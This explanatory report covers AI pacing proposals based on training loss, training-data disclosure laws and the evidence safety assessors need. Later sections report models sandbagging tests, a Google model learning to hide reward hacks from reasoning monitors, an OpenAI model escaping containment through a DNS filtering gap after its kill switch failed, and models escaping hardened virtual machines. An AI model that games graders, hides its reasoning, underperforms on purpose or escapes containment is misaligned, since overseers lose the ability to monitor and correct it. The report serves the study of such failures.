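The explanation matters because a backlog eventually runs out, whereas the loss might keep falling this fast if OpenAI's models had begun to speed up the research behind their successors. At METR's later rate, getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take only about five months. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a similar burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing.

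The shape of the curve may also be an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern, according to Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out text. This could happen if, for instance, OpenAI's engineers wrote much of the test code with help from its models. Newer models might then predict that code better because they had trained on more code in the same style.

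OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing how much computation each run used. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve of loss against computation as the earlier ones, OpenAI mainly trained larger models. If they lie below it, the methods or the data improved. The dates when pretraining ended would also help, because a company can hold a model back for months and then release it close to the next one. Losses on text without code would show whether the models had improved generally or mostly at predicting code.

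### Similar loss, different ability

Kaplan compares the losses with scores on a capability index, AECI. oaoage reports these figures:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, which suggests that they share a base model or have very similar ones. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1 and o3 to reason at length before they answer. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI itself points out that this reasoning does not lower the loss. In the loss test, a model predicts the next token of a text that somebody else wrote, so it cannot reason first. The effect is smaller in Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

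An agreement among companies not to go below a loss of 0.90, for example, would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

The loss and the capability scores also began to improve faster at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat then. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither Epoch's index nor METR's showed a break in trend.

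Techkoll describes an explanation that METR researchers proposed in a short note on 5 December. They think models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason for longer. Both indices allow models to use varying numbers of tokens, so this skill can raise scores even when the base model barely improves. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year. Better use of tokens might account for 9 points in 2025 and pretraining for 1, and in 2026 the split might be 3 and 7. The index would rise in a straight line while the loss curve bent sharply. The explanation fits the data, but METR presents it as a hypothesis and reviews such notes less than its research reports.

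### Anthropic's answer

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's losses in return. The two companies' loss values are not comparable because each measured its models on its own code. A loss of 0.8 on tidy, repetitive code may be worse than 0.9 on unusual code, and different tokenizers would skew the comparison further. Kaplan considers only the slopes comparable. Even these depend somewhat on the text, but readers can still safely judge whether each curve became steeper. METR thinks Anthropic's did in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat.

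Kaplan has three objections to using loss as a limit. The most basic is that loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, as the o3 example shows.

Developers could also change the number without changing what the model can do, through how they arrange training or format the evaluation, as oaoage's summary mentions. A company close to the limit could leave most of the code out of pretraining, measure the loss, and then add the code in midtraining. Its finished model might be just as capable. Developers already disagree about where pretraining ends, so a rule would have to define precisely when to measure the loss.

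A limit on pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Lorica notes that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. A company might then make a large jump as soon as it was allowed to continue.

These are strong objections to a limit based on loss alone, though Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measurements. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that loss is a much better basis for pacing than computation because AI-assisted research seems to improve efficiency a great deal. A company that learned to train the same model with a tenth of the computation could then train a better one without exceeding a computation limit, but the better model's lower loss would still count toward a loss limit.

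Kaplan proposes to track AI's overall ability together with its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. It had already suggested related measures in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. These cover how much research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

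In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would instead restrict the computation that companies spend on making models more capable. Their definition counts doubtful cases as capabilities work, because a company could otherwise relabel its projects to avoid the limit. The restriction would cover reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, but enforcing it would require inspecting what the company's computers were doing, while a loss limit needs only a test at an agreed point in training. A loss limit seems more useful as a signal that a model needs closer testing than as the main restriction on development.

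### What Microsoft disclosed about MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* contains much of the information missing from the two loss curves. The base model is a mixture of experts with 962 billion parameters, of which 34.7 billion are active. Microsoft trained it on about 8,000 GB200 chips, with 30 trillion tokens in pretraining and another 3.55 trillion in midtraining. Training took about 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule, about 2.8 times the same estimate for Marin 535B.

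The report describes the scaling ladder in enough detail for somebody else to build similar models. It defines eight sizes, from 365 million active parameters to 35.6 billion, and the number of layers determines most of the other dimensions. To judge a proposed change, Microsoft fits a scaling law of the same form as Marin's to the ladder of its current design. It then calculates an efficiency gain:

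EG = cost for the current design to reach a given loss ÷ cost for the proposed design to reach it.

An EG of 1.2 means that the current design would need 20 percent more computation to match the proposal. Microsoft also calculates the ratio using training time instead, and the two results can conflict. Microsoft's own layout alternates layers of experts with ordinary layers. The company compared it with a layout that has experts in every layer, including one shared expert, and is fairly close to Marin's design. That layout had an EG of 1.03 for computation but only 0.82 for time, so it needed slightly fewer operations but about 22 percent more time to reach the same loss. The result depends on Microsoft's software and might not hold for Marin, but it would be useful to a team planning a similar model.

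A mixture of experts can drop tokens when too many go to one expert. Microsoft also found that even a low rate of dropping could change which method of balancing the experts performed best, so it adopted software that drops no tokens, as Marin did.

Readers can identify a weakness in Microsoft's ladder from the published settings. Microsoft ran most of its architecture tests at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, but trained the final model at about 970. In Marin's trials, one instability appeared only in models trained for unusually long relative to their size. Microsoft's shorter tests could miss a similar fault.

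Microsoft is specific about its data policy too. It processed every source itself, including academic papers, and long appendices describe how it handled web pages, PDFs, books and public code. It used no open training datasets and no synthetic text in pretraining, and it tried to remove AI-generated text from the material it collected. Marin, by contrast, relies on open datasets and a good deal of synthetic text. Outsiders can search Marin's sources for synthetic text or a particular document, but they have to trust Microsoft's description of its own.

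The report's table of contents lists safety evaluations and both internal and independent red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, but no release of the weights, data or code. Some of the training text is licensed, so Microsoft probably could not republish all of it. With only the report, an outsider could not trace an answer to a training document, test a checkpoint or rerun part of the training.

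### A curve without a recipe and a recipe without the leading scale

| Question | OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves | Microsoft's report |
|---|---|---|
| Is pretraining at a leading company speeding up? | Yes, at least on the company's own code | One model cannot show a trend |
| How much computation did a model take? | Unknown | About 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Why did the loss improve? | Several explanations fit | Microsoft measured the effect of individual design choices |
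| Can an outsider repeat any of the measurements? | No | Yes, with small models and other data |

Repeating Microsoft's smaller tests would be cheap. The smallest model on the ladder needs about 8 × 10^19 FLOP at 100 tokens per active parameter. That would cost about $140 at the speed and price of Olmo 3's pretraining, although a mixture of experts would probably run less efficiently. A university group could therefore train several sizes of both layouts and check whether alternating the layers saves time on its own machines. It could also test whether the advantage holds with different data or software, which Microsoft's report could not show.

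Nobody can do anything similar with OpenAI's curve, but it shows that OpenAI had an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra and that progress in pretraining had resumed after nearly three years. Outsiders would not otherwise know this. A government deciding whether to prepare for faster progress would learn more from these facts than from how Microsoft arranged its model's experts. It would still not know whether to expect the same pace in 2027, because the pace depends on methods and computation that OpenAI did not disclose.

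Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. If that access covers training runs, the evaluators could confidentially recompute the losses on the private code and compare them with the computation used, without Anthropic having to publish the code or the training recipe.

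## Training data summaries required by law

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft chose how much to reveal about their training losses and recipes. They have less choice about training data, because the European Union and California both require a public summary of it. Neither requires enough detail for an outsider to rebuild the dataset. California has a second law, for models trained with the most computation, and a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. These two laws are about managing catastrophic risks, and California's does not require developers to disclose anything about training data.

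| Law | Who must comply | What the public gets | What only officials get |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Summary of training content | Technical documentation, on request |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Providers of models presumed or judged to pose systemic risk | The same summary | Documentation, risk assessments and incident reports |
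| California AB 2013 | Anyone offering generative AI to Californians | Answers on 12 points about the data | Nothing |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Short report; from large companies, also a safety framework and risk summaries | Incident reports; from large companies, also summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developers of the same models | Safety plans and transparency reports | Incident reports |

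### The EU's public summary

EU law requires developers to publish a summary of the training data for every general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task), including models with an open-source licence. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must fill in. They must publish the completed form by the day the model goes on the EU market, but they have until August 2027 for models already on the market before 2 August 2025. The form covers every stage of training, including post-training, but the required detail depends on where the data came from.

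| Kind of data | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for the large ones, a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Pages the developer's own crawlers collected | The crawlers' names and behaviour, the dates, and the top 10 percent of web domains by amount of content |
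| Users' data | Whether the developer used it, and which services it came from |
| Synthetic data | The names of the models that wrote it, if they are on the market |

Smaller companies can list the top 5 percent of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

The developer reports the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle box covers a ten-thousandfold range, so Olmo 3 7B, with about 6 trillion tokens, would fall in the same box as a student project trained on 2 billion. The developer does not have to report the data mixture on the form.

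A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 percent of all the public data of its kind. Marin had about 23.1 trillion tokens left after removing duplicates, so its cutoff would be about 0.7 trillion tokens. At most 33 datasets can each exceed 3 percent of a total, so Marin could fill in this part of the form correctly by naming no more than 33 of its 152 sources.

### What EU officials can see

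The AI Act also requires providers to keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office (the Commission's supervisory body for these models) and national authorities. It covers the design choices and the reasons for them, the training methods, the origin and selection of the data, the computation and energy used, and the results of evaluations. This documentation is much closer to a training record than the public summary is, but the public has no right to see it.

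Open-source models are exempt from this documentation unless they pose systemic risk. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free licence and publish its weights, information about its architecture and information on how to use it. The developer does not have to publish training data, code or logs. The exemption makes little difference for Marin, whose public record already contains most of what officials would ask for. For an open-weight model with secret training data, the exemption removes the only detailed account that the Act would otherwise require.

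The Digital Omnibus, a package of EU amendments in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, but enforcement for general-purpose models began on 2 August as planned. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

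According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law and contacted developers that had published no summary. Companies have to answer formal requests, so officials can learn what the summaries omit. But the AI Office will not check whether a developer trained on a particular book or article.

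### California and New York

California's training data law, AB 2013, has no threshold for computation or company size. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) shows that "developer" includes individuals and public agencies as well as companies. Its exemptions cover systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to the federal government, but not open-source models.

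The law lists 12 points, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their purpose and size, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal information. Many need only a yes or no, and the size can be a general range. An earlier draft required a "description of each dataset". The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup writes that the legislature replaced this with a "high-level summary" because a detailed account might let competitors work out exactly what a model was trained on. The firm also warns that a developer might list its sources together without indicating which dataset came from which owner.

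SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every developer of such a model has to publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also have to explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks and publish summaries of their risk assessments. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why.

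The confidential reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, large companies normally send it a summary of the risks from using their own models internally. All developers above the threshold must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Members of the public can't obtain these reports through the state's public records law.

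New York's RAISE Act originally combined the 10^26 threshold with a training cost of over $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the final version covers the same models as California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, exempts academic research, and drops the third-party audits in earlier drafts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so New York's requirements may become more detailed than California's.

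### Inkling's two data statements

Thinking Machines Lab, led by Mira Murati, released the weights of a model called Inkling in July 2026. According to the blogger Willison in *67 posts tagged “training-data”*, the model has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. He found "almost nothing of interest" in the company's data statement.

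That statement, Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation*, describes "general practices, not specific to any single model". It does not name a law, but its nine headings cover the 12 points of AB 2013 in the same order, so the company almost certainly published it to comply with the California law. Some entries are less specific than the law's requirements. For example, the law requires developers to say whether their datasets include personal information, and the statement says only that they "may" include it.

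Thinking Machines Lab responded to the EU requirement separately, in its *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026). It is specific to Inkling and somewhat more informative, but it omits several things the form requires. The company confirmed that it used crawlers but entered "N/A" in the field for their names. Where the form requires a list of domains, the company described the kinds of content and named no websites. It also confirmed that other models generated some of the training data, but did not identify any of them.

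Marin's catalogue has a separate entry for each dataset. The entry for the Stack v3, a collection of program code, is much more useful to someone looking for their own work.

| | Inkling, for California | Inkling, for the EU | Marin, the Stack v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Public data, partners and internally generated data | Common Crawl, plus unnamed datasets and websites | The Hugging Face repository that Marin downloads |
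| Version | None | None | Fixed where possible |
| Amount | "trillions of tokens" | More than 10 trillion text tokens | A token count for this dataset |
| Rights | Some content may be protected | Some content is licensed and some may be protected | The dataset's licence |

A programmer who finds the Stack v3 in Marin's catalogue can search that dataset for her code and ask Hugging Face to remove it from future versions. She would learn from Inkling's EU summary only that the crawlers had collected "code repositories".

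Inkling's summary is better than most from large companies. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the EU summaries for transparency and usefulness. Its *Inkling* (2026) gives the model's summary a C+ for both. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives most of the summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

### Which thresholds Marin 535B would cross

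The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

Huxiu's figure for Marin 535B is 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The 6 × N × D rule gives about 1.1 × 10^25 for Inkling.

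| Threshold | Marin 535B | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model: 10^23 | 27 times the threshold | About 110 times |
| EU, systemic risk: 10^25 | 27 percent of it | About 110 percent |
| California and New York: 10^26 | 2.7 percent of it | About 11 percent |

Marin is clearly below the 10^25 threshold, since post-training would have to use 2.7 times as much computation as pretraining to reach it. Inkling may be above it, but the estimate is only about 10 percent over the threshold, and such estimates can easily be off by that much. If the official count is also above 10^25, Inkling loses the open-source exemption from technical documentation, and the AI Office can ask for the details missing from Inkling's public summary.

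Marin's 535B run, the most openly documented at this scale, would probably escape the strictest safety duties. It falls below the 10^25 FLOP threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, although the Commission can also classify models below that threshold as a systemic risk. None of the thresholds would require Marin to test the model for dangerous abilities. If Marin releases the model to the public, it will need a training data summary for California, and another for the EU if the release falls within the AI Act's scope. It could write both from its existing catalogue.

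The thresholds deliberately leave out openness and use computation as a rough measure of how capable, and therefore how dangerous, a model might be. A small non-profit also has good reason to want light duties. But a fixed threshold becomes less useful as training methods grow more efficient. SB 53 partly addresses this by having a state agency recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update its definitions.

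### Are short summaries enough?

The main argument for keeping summaries short is that data choices are valuable. xAI sued California in December 2025, arguing that AB 2013 would destroy trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's claim that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". Marin's thousand trial mixtures show how much work these choices can take, and a competitor who knew the result could skip that work.

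In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. The judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had described its own only in general terms. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, xAI had not claimed that its cleaning methods were distinctive. The company appealed. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had not published a decision ten days later.

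The trade-secret argument is strongest for mixture weights and filtering methods, which the EU form already lets developers keep private. The argument is much weaker for a crawler's name or the date of a Common Crawl snapshot. The Commission weighed secrecy against the public's interest when it designed the form, so a company that leaves required fields vague is claiming more secrecy than the Commission allowed.

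Developers also have a financial reason to be vague. Willison describes Anthropic's agreement to pay authors at least $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, over pirated copies. A detailed list of sources would make such claims easier to bring, including some against developers who had broken no law. But one stated purpose of the EU summary is to help rights holders enforce their rights, so the risk of valid claims is a poor reason to weaken it.

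The remaining argument is that preparing the document could be a serious burden for a small team with hundreds of sources. The grades suggest that the burden is manageable, even for developers far smaller than OpenAI or Google. The French company Pleias gets an A+ for both transparency and usefulness, and the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus model gets an A and an A+.

Thin summaries do little for the people they are meant to help. When enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that no provider had named the websites it crawled and that many summaries were hard to find. The lab has since found 80 summaries, but it lists 46 models that appear to need one and have none. One of these is gpt-oss, the OpenAI model that generated some of Marin's synthetic text, so readers who trace that text to its source will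 find no public summary of the data used to train the model.

Campaigners also make a safety argument for disclosure. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of AI for biological or chemical weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done so without information about the data. That is a good reason to require disclosure, but the current forms wouldn't show whether the developer had removed that data. AB 2013 asks in general terms how the developer cleaned its data and why. The EU form asks about the removal of illegal content, but a virology paper that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous is usually legal.

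## What a safety assessment needs that a training record does not contain

A safety assessor wants to know what harm a model could do and what would prevent it. Someone with all of Marin's public files could calculate how much computation the 535B run used, date every change to it and search the source datasets for virology papers. They still wouldn't know whether the finished model could help a novice make a pathogen, because finding that out requires testing the model and the people using it.

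Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an idea of how much else an assessment covers. It deals with model training in about a page, while its sections on misuse, safeguards and loss of control (an AI system acting against its developers' wishes when they can't easily stop it) run from page 13 to past page 90. Most of the report's topics fall under the first four questions below. The last question concerns the company more than the model.

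| Assessor's question | Public records that help | What no log, data mixture or checkpoint contains |
|---|---|---|
| What dangerous things can the model do? | Data mixture, to choose what to test; checkpoints, to run the tests on | Trials of what people achieve with the model's help |
| How does it tend to behave? | Checkpoints; post-training tasks, graders and lineage | Its conduct in real use, with real users and tools |
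| Do the safeguards hold? | Final weights, for safeguards trained into the model | Tests of the filters and monitoring around a hosted model |
| What happened during training? | Training log; the model's attempts during reinforcement learning | Security breaches, and the reasons for private decisions |
| How does the company secure the model and use it internally? | None | All of it, including who can copy the weights and what the model may do unsupervised |

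Checkpoints are the most useful of these records because outsiders can run their own tests on them. The log and the data mixture are mainly useful for deciding what to test.

### What only tests can show

The most direct way to measure a dangerous ability is to see what people can do with the model's help. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes a trial in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, with and without the model. If 4 of 40 novices succeed without the model and 10 of 40 succeed with it, the model has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points. No record of the model's training could contain the baseline of 4 in 40, because it depends on the novices and the other help available to them.

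Even a developer with a complete private record has to run tests like these. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could consult its own logs and data, but it still ran additional evaluations before concluding two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, that the model had reached the threshold.

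Companies often justify a release partly by arguing that the risk is below a certain level. A hard test supports that argument if the model fails it. Once a model passes every available test, the results show only that it is at least capable enough to pass them. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that developers are close to this point. Training loss can't replace harder tests, because it doesn't show which abilities a model has.

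A model might also fail a test on purpose. Google covers this possibility in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. With open weights, an outsider can fine-tune the model on a few similar tasks. If its score jumps, the model probably already had the ability.

### Removing hazardous text before pretraining

The best evidence that open training records help with safety comes from experiments that changed the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained on little text about dangerous biology would be harder to misuse. The question matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can fine-tune them to stop refusing. According to the paper, attackers can undo existing safeguards within several hundred training steps, and often fewer.

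The researchers, mostly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of public web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They trained one model on the unfiltered data. For the others, they filtered the text and replaced what they removed, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

The full filter has two stages. First, a simple program searches each document for terms that another language model had extracted from 24,453 biology papers. If a document contains at least two of these terms, a small classifier estimates whether its content is hazardous. More than 90 percent of documents never reach the classifier, so it used less than 1 percent as many operations as training. The researchers also tried a stricter version that deleted every document flagged in the first stage, about 8 percent of the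 pretraining documents.

The researchers tested the filtered models with questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. On the original test, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that models could answer without seeing the question, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

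The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the missing biology. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training could resist. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly broke one of those later safeguards but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the missing biology.

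This is a modest barrier in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little. They think good data would be harder to get than computing time, since the biology papers and questions they used came from a project that cost over $200,000.

Filtering also fails if the attacker supplies the missing facts. When the researchers put a relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A model that can search the web could find such text itself. A method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous material, made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

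The experiment makes the data mixture much more informative to an assessor. If a developer shows that it removed a subject from pretraining, that is some evidence that the model can't easily recall it, whether or not the model refuses requests about it. But the developer has to give details. Several leading companies had said that they filter harmful text, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how well the filter worked. For example, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* mentions "safety filtering" in line with the company's commitment to safety.

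The experiment also gives a rough price for checking Marin's data. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or 2,900 chip-hours for roughly 550 billion tokens. At the same rate, checking Marin's 23.1 trillion tokens would take about 120,000 chip-hours, or $240,000 at the $2 per chip-hour that Ai2 assumed for Olmo 3. Checking a random sample of 1 percent would cost about $2,400 and be enough to estimate how much hazardous biology the data contains.

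### How text about AI affects a model's conduct

Pretraining data can also influence how a model tends to behave. Web text is full of stories, news and research about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. If a developer then trains a model to act as an AI assistant, the model might imitate the AI systems in that text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data.

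The researchers trained four models, one on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added invented documents, about 1 percent of the training tokens, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in difficult situations. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the model's developers or users would want. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own values.

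| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios matched by added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The researchers wrote no documents for the scenarios in the right-hand column. The bad examples had no effect in those scenarios, but the good examples still worked, so the model had learned more from them than a set of matching answers.

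The figures near 50 percent are hard to interpret because the researchers presented the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first would score exactly 50 percent. The 51 percent in the table could therefore come from a model with no preference for either option. The fall to 9 percent is much stronger evidence than the rise from 45 to 51 percent that pretraining data can change behaviour.

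All four models then went through the same post-training, using Olmo 3's public data. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Even the model trained on the bad examples did better than the ordinary one. An assessor who found many stories about malicious AI in a data mixture therefore couldn't conclude that the finished model would behave badly.

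Adding the good examples only in the last 1 percent of training before post-training had a similar effect to using them throughout, with final rates of 15.2 percent and 13.2 percent respectively. So a short, late change to the data can have a large effect on conduct, and a summary of the whole mixture could easily hide it.

Open records made this experiment much cheaper. The ordinary model started from a public checkpoint released with *Deep Ignorance*, and the researchers reused it for the versions with late additions. Each full run they could skip saved about 20,000 H100-hours, or $40,000 at Ai2's price. The researchers also used Olmo 3 models to write some of the invented documents.

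Tice and colleagues also tested checkpoints from midtraining. One model seemed to become better behaved as it was trained on more documents about badly behaved AI, and they can't explain why. Tests of the final model alone would not have revealed this change. They released their models and data, so others can investigate.

Public checkpoints also let outsiders run tests devised after a model's release. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives the example of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model that turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could make that reasoning less reliable for monitoring. Nobody had noticed this at release because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet. If a company withdraws an old model before the next such test appears, outsiders can still run the test on a checkpoint they have already downloaded.

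### A penalty on Google's model's reasoning

Some of the most useful safety evidence of 2026 came from the leading companies' own accounts of what had gone wrong. In October, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a problem with reinforcement learning at Google. A model can learn shortcuts that satisfy the grader, which researchers call reward hacking, and developers read the model's written reasoning to catch these shortcuts.

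In one run, Google accidentally penalized the model for shortcuts that appeared in its written reasoning. A model can avoid that penalty by working honestly or by taking shortcuts without mentioning them. Cheng quotes the results from Google's safety report. Words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

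If those signs are a fair measure of the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end of training for every 100 at the start, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, and Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

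Outsiders could not have discovered this by testing Gemini, because the run was small and did not contribute to any production model. A loss curve or a list of datasets wouldn't have revealed it either. Google's reinforcement learning is private, but a sufficiently open developer could have exposed the same fault by publishing the model's attempts, the scoring program and the text that the program could see. Other researchers could then have counted the unmentioned hacks themselves.

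### OpenAI's training pause

OpenAI's incident concerned security, which training logs hardly cover. On 20 September 2026, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model had found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

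If OpenAI had published a live training log, outsiders might have seen activity stop for eleven days. The gap would have been suspicious, since BLOOM's longest stoppages lasted five to ten hours, but a power failure or a chip shortage would have looked the same in the log. To learn the cause, outsiders would have needed network records and a record of the model's actions, which even the most open developers don't normally include in a training log.

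OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the stronger containment the company built before it resumed training. OpenAI then had its strongest models attack it. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to isolate a program), reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. A detailed description of these weaknesses would help a safety assessor, but if OpenAI published one before fixing them, attackers could use it too.

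In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's precautions for research, internal use and public release. According to the summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now runs offline, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a halt, after which the model's output should stop within 35 seconds. OpenAI already had a kill switch in September, so an assessor would want to see the results of unannounced drills.

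OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case like those used in aviation, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents. Marin's usual records would provide only a small part of this documentation.

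Outsiders can't rely on companies to provide these accounts. Google had voluntarily committed to the White House to publish reports that included its safety evaluations and the results of adversarial tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Google then released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, apparently breaking that promise. Google's disclosure about the penalty is valuable, but nobody outside the company knows how many similar faults it has found and not described.

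### Do findings from open runs apply to the leading models?

The gap in training compute between Marin 535B and most of Anthropic's 2026 models is smaller than many people assumed. Kaplan wrote in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Marin 535B used about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so a model below 10^26 would have used at most about 37 times as much, and Marin has already forecast loss across a 300-fold gap.

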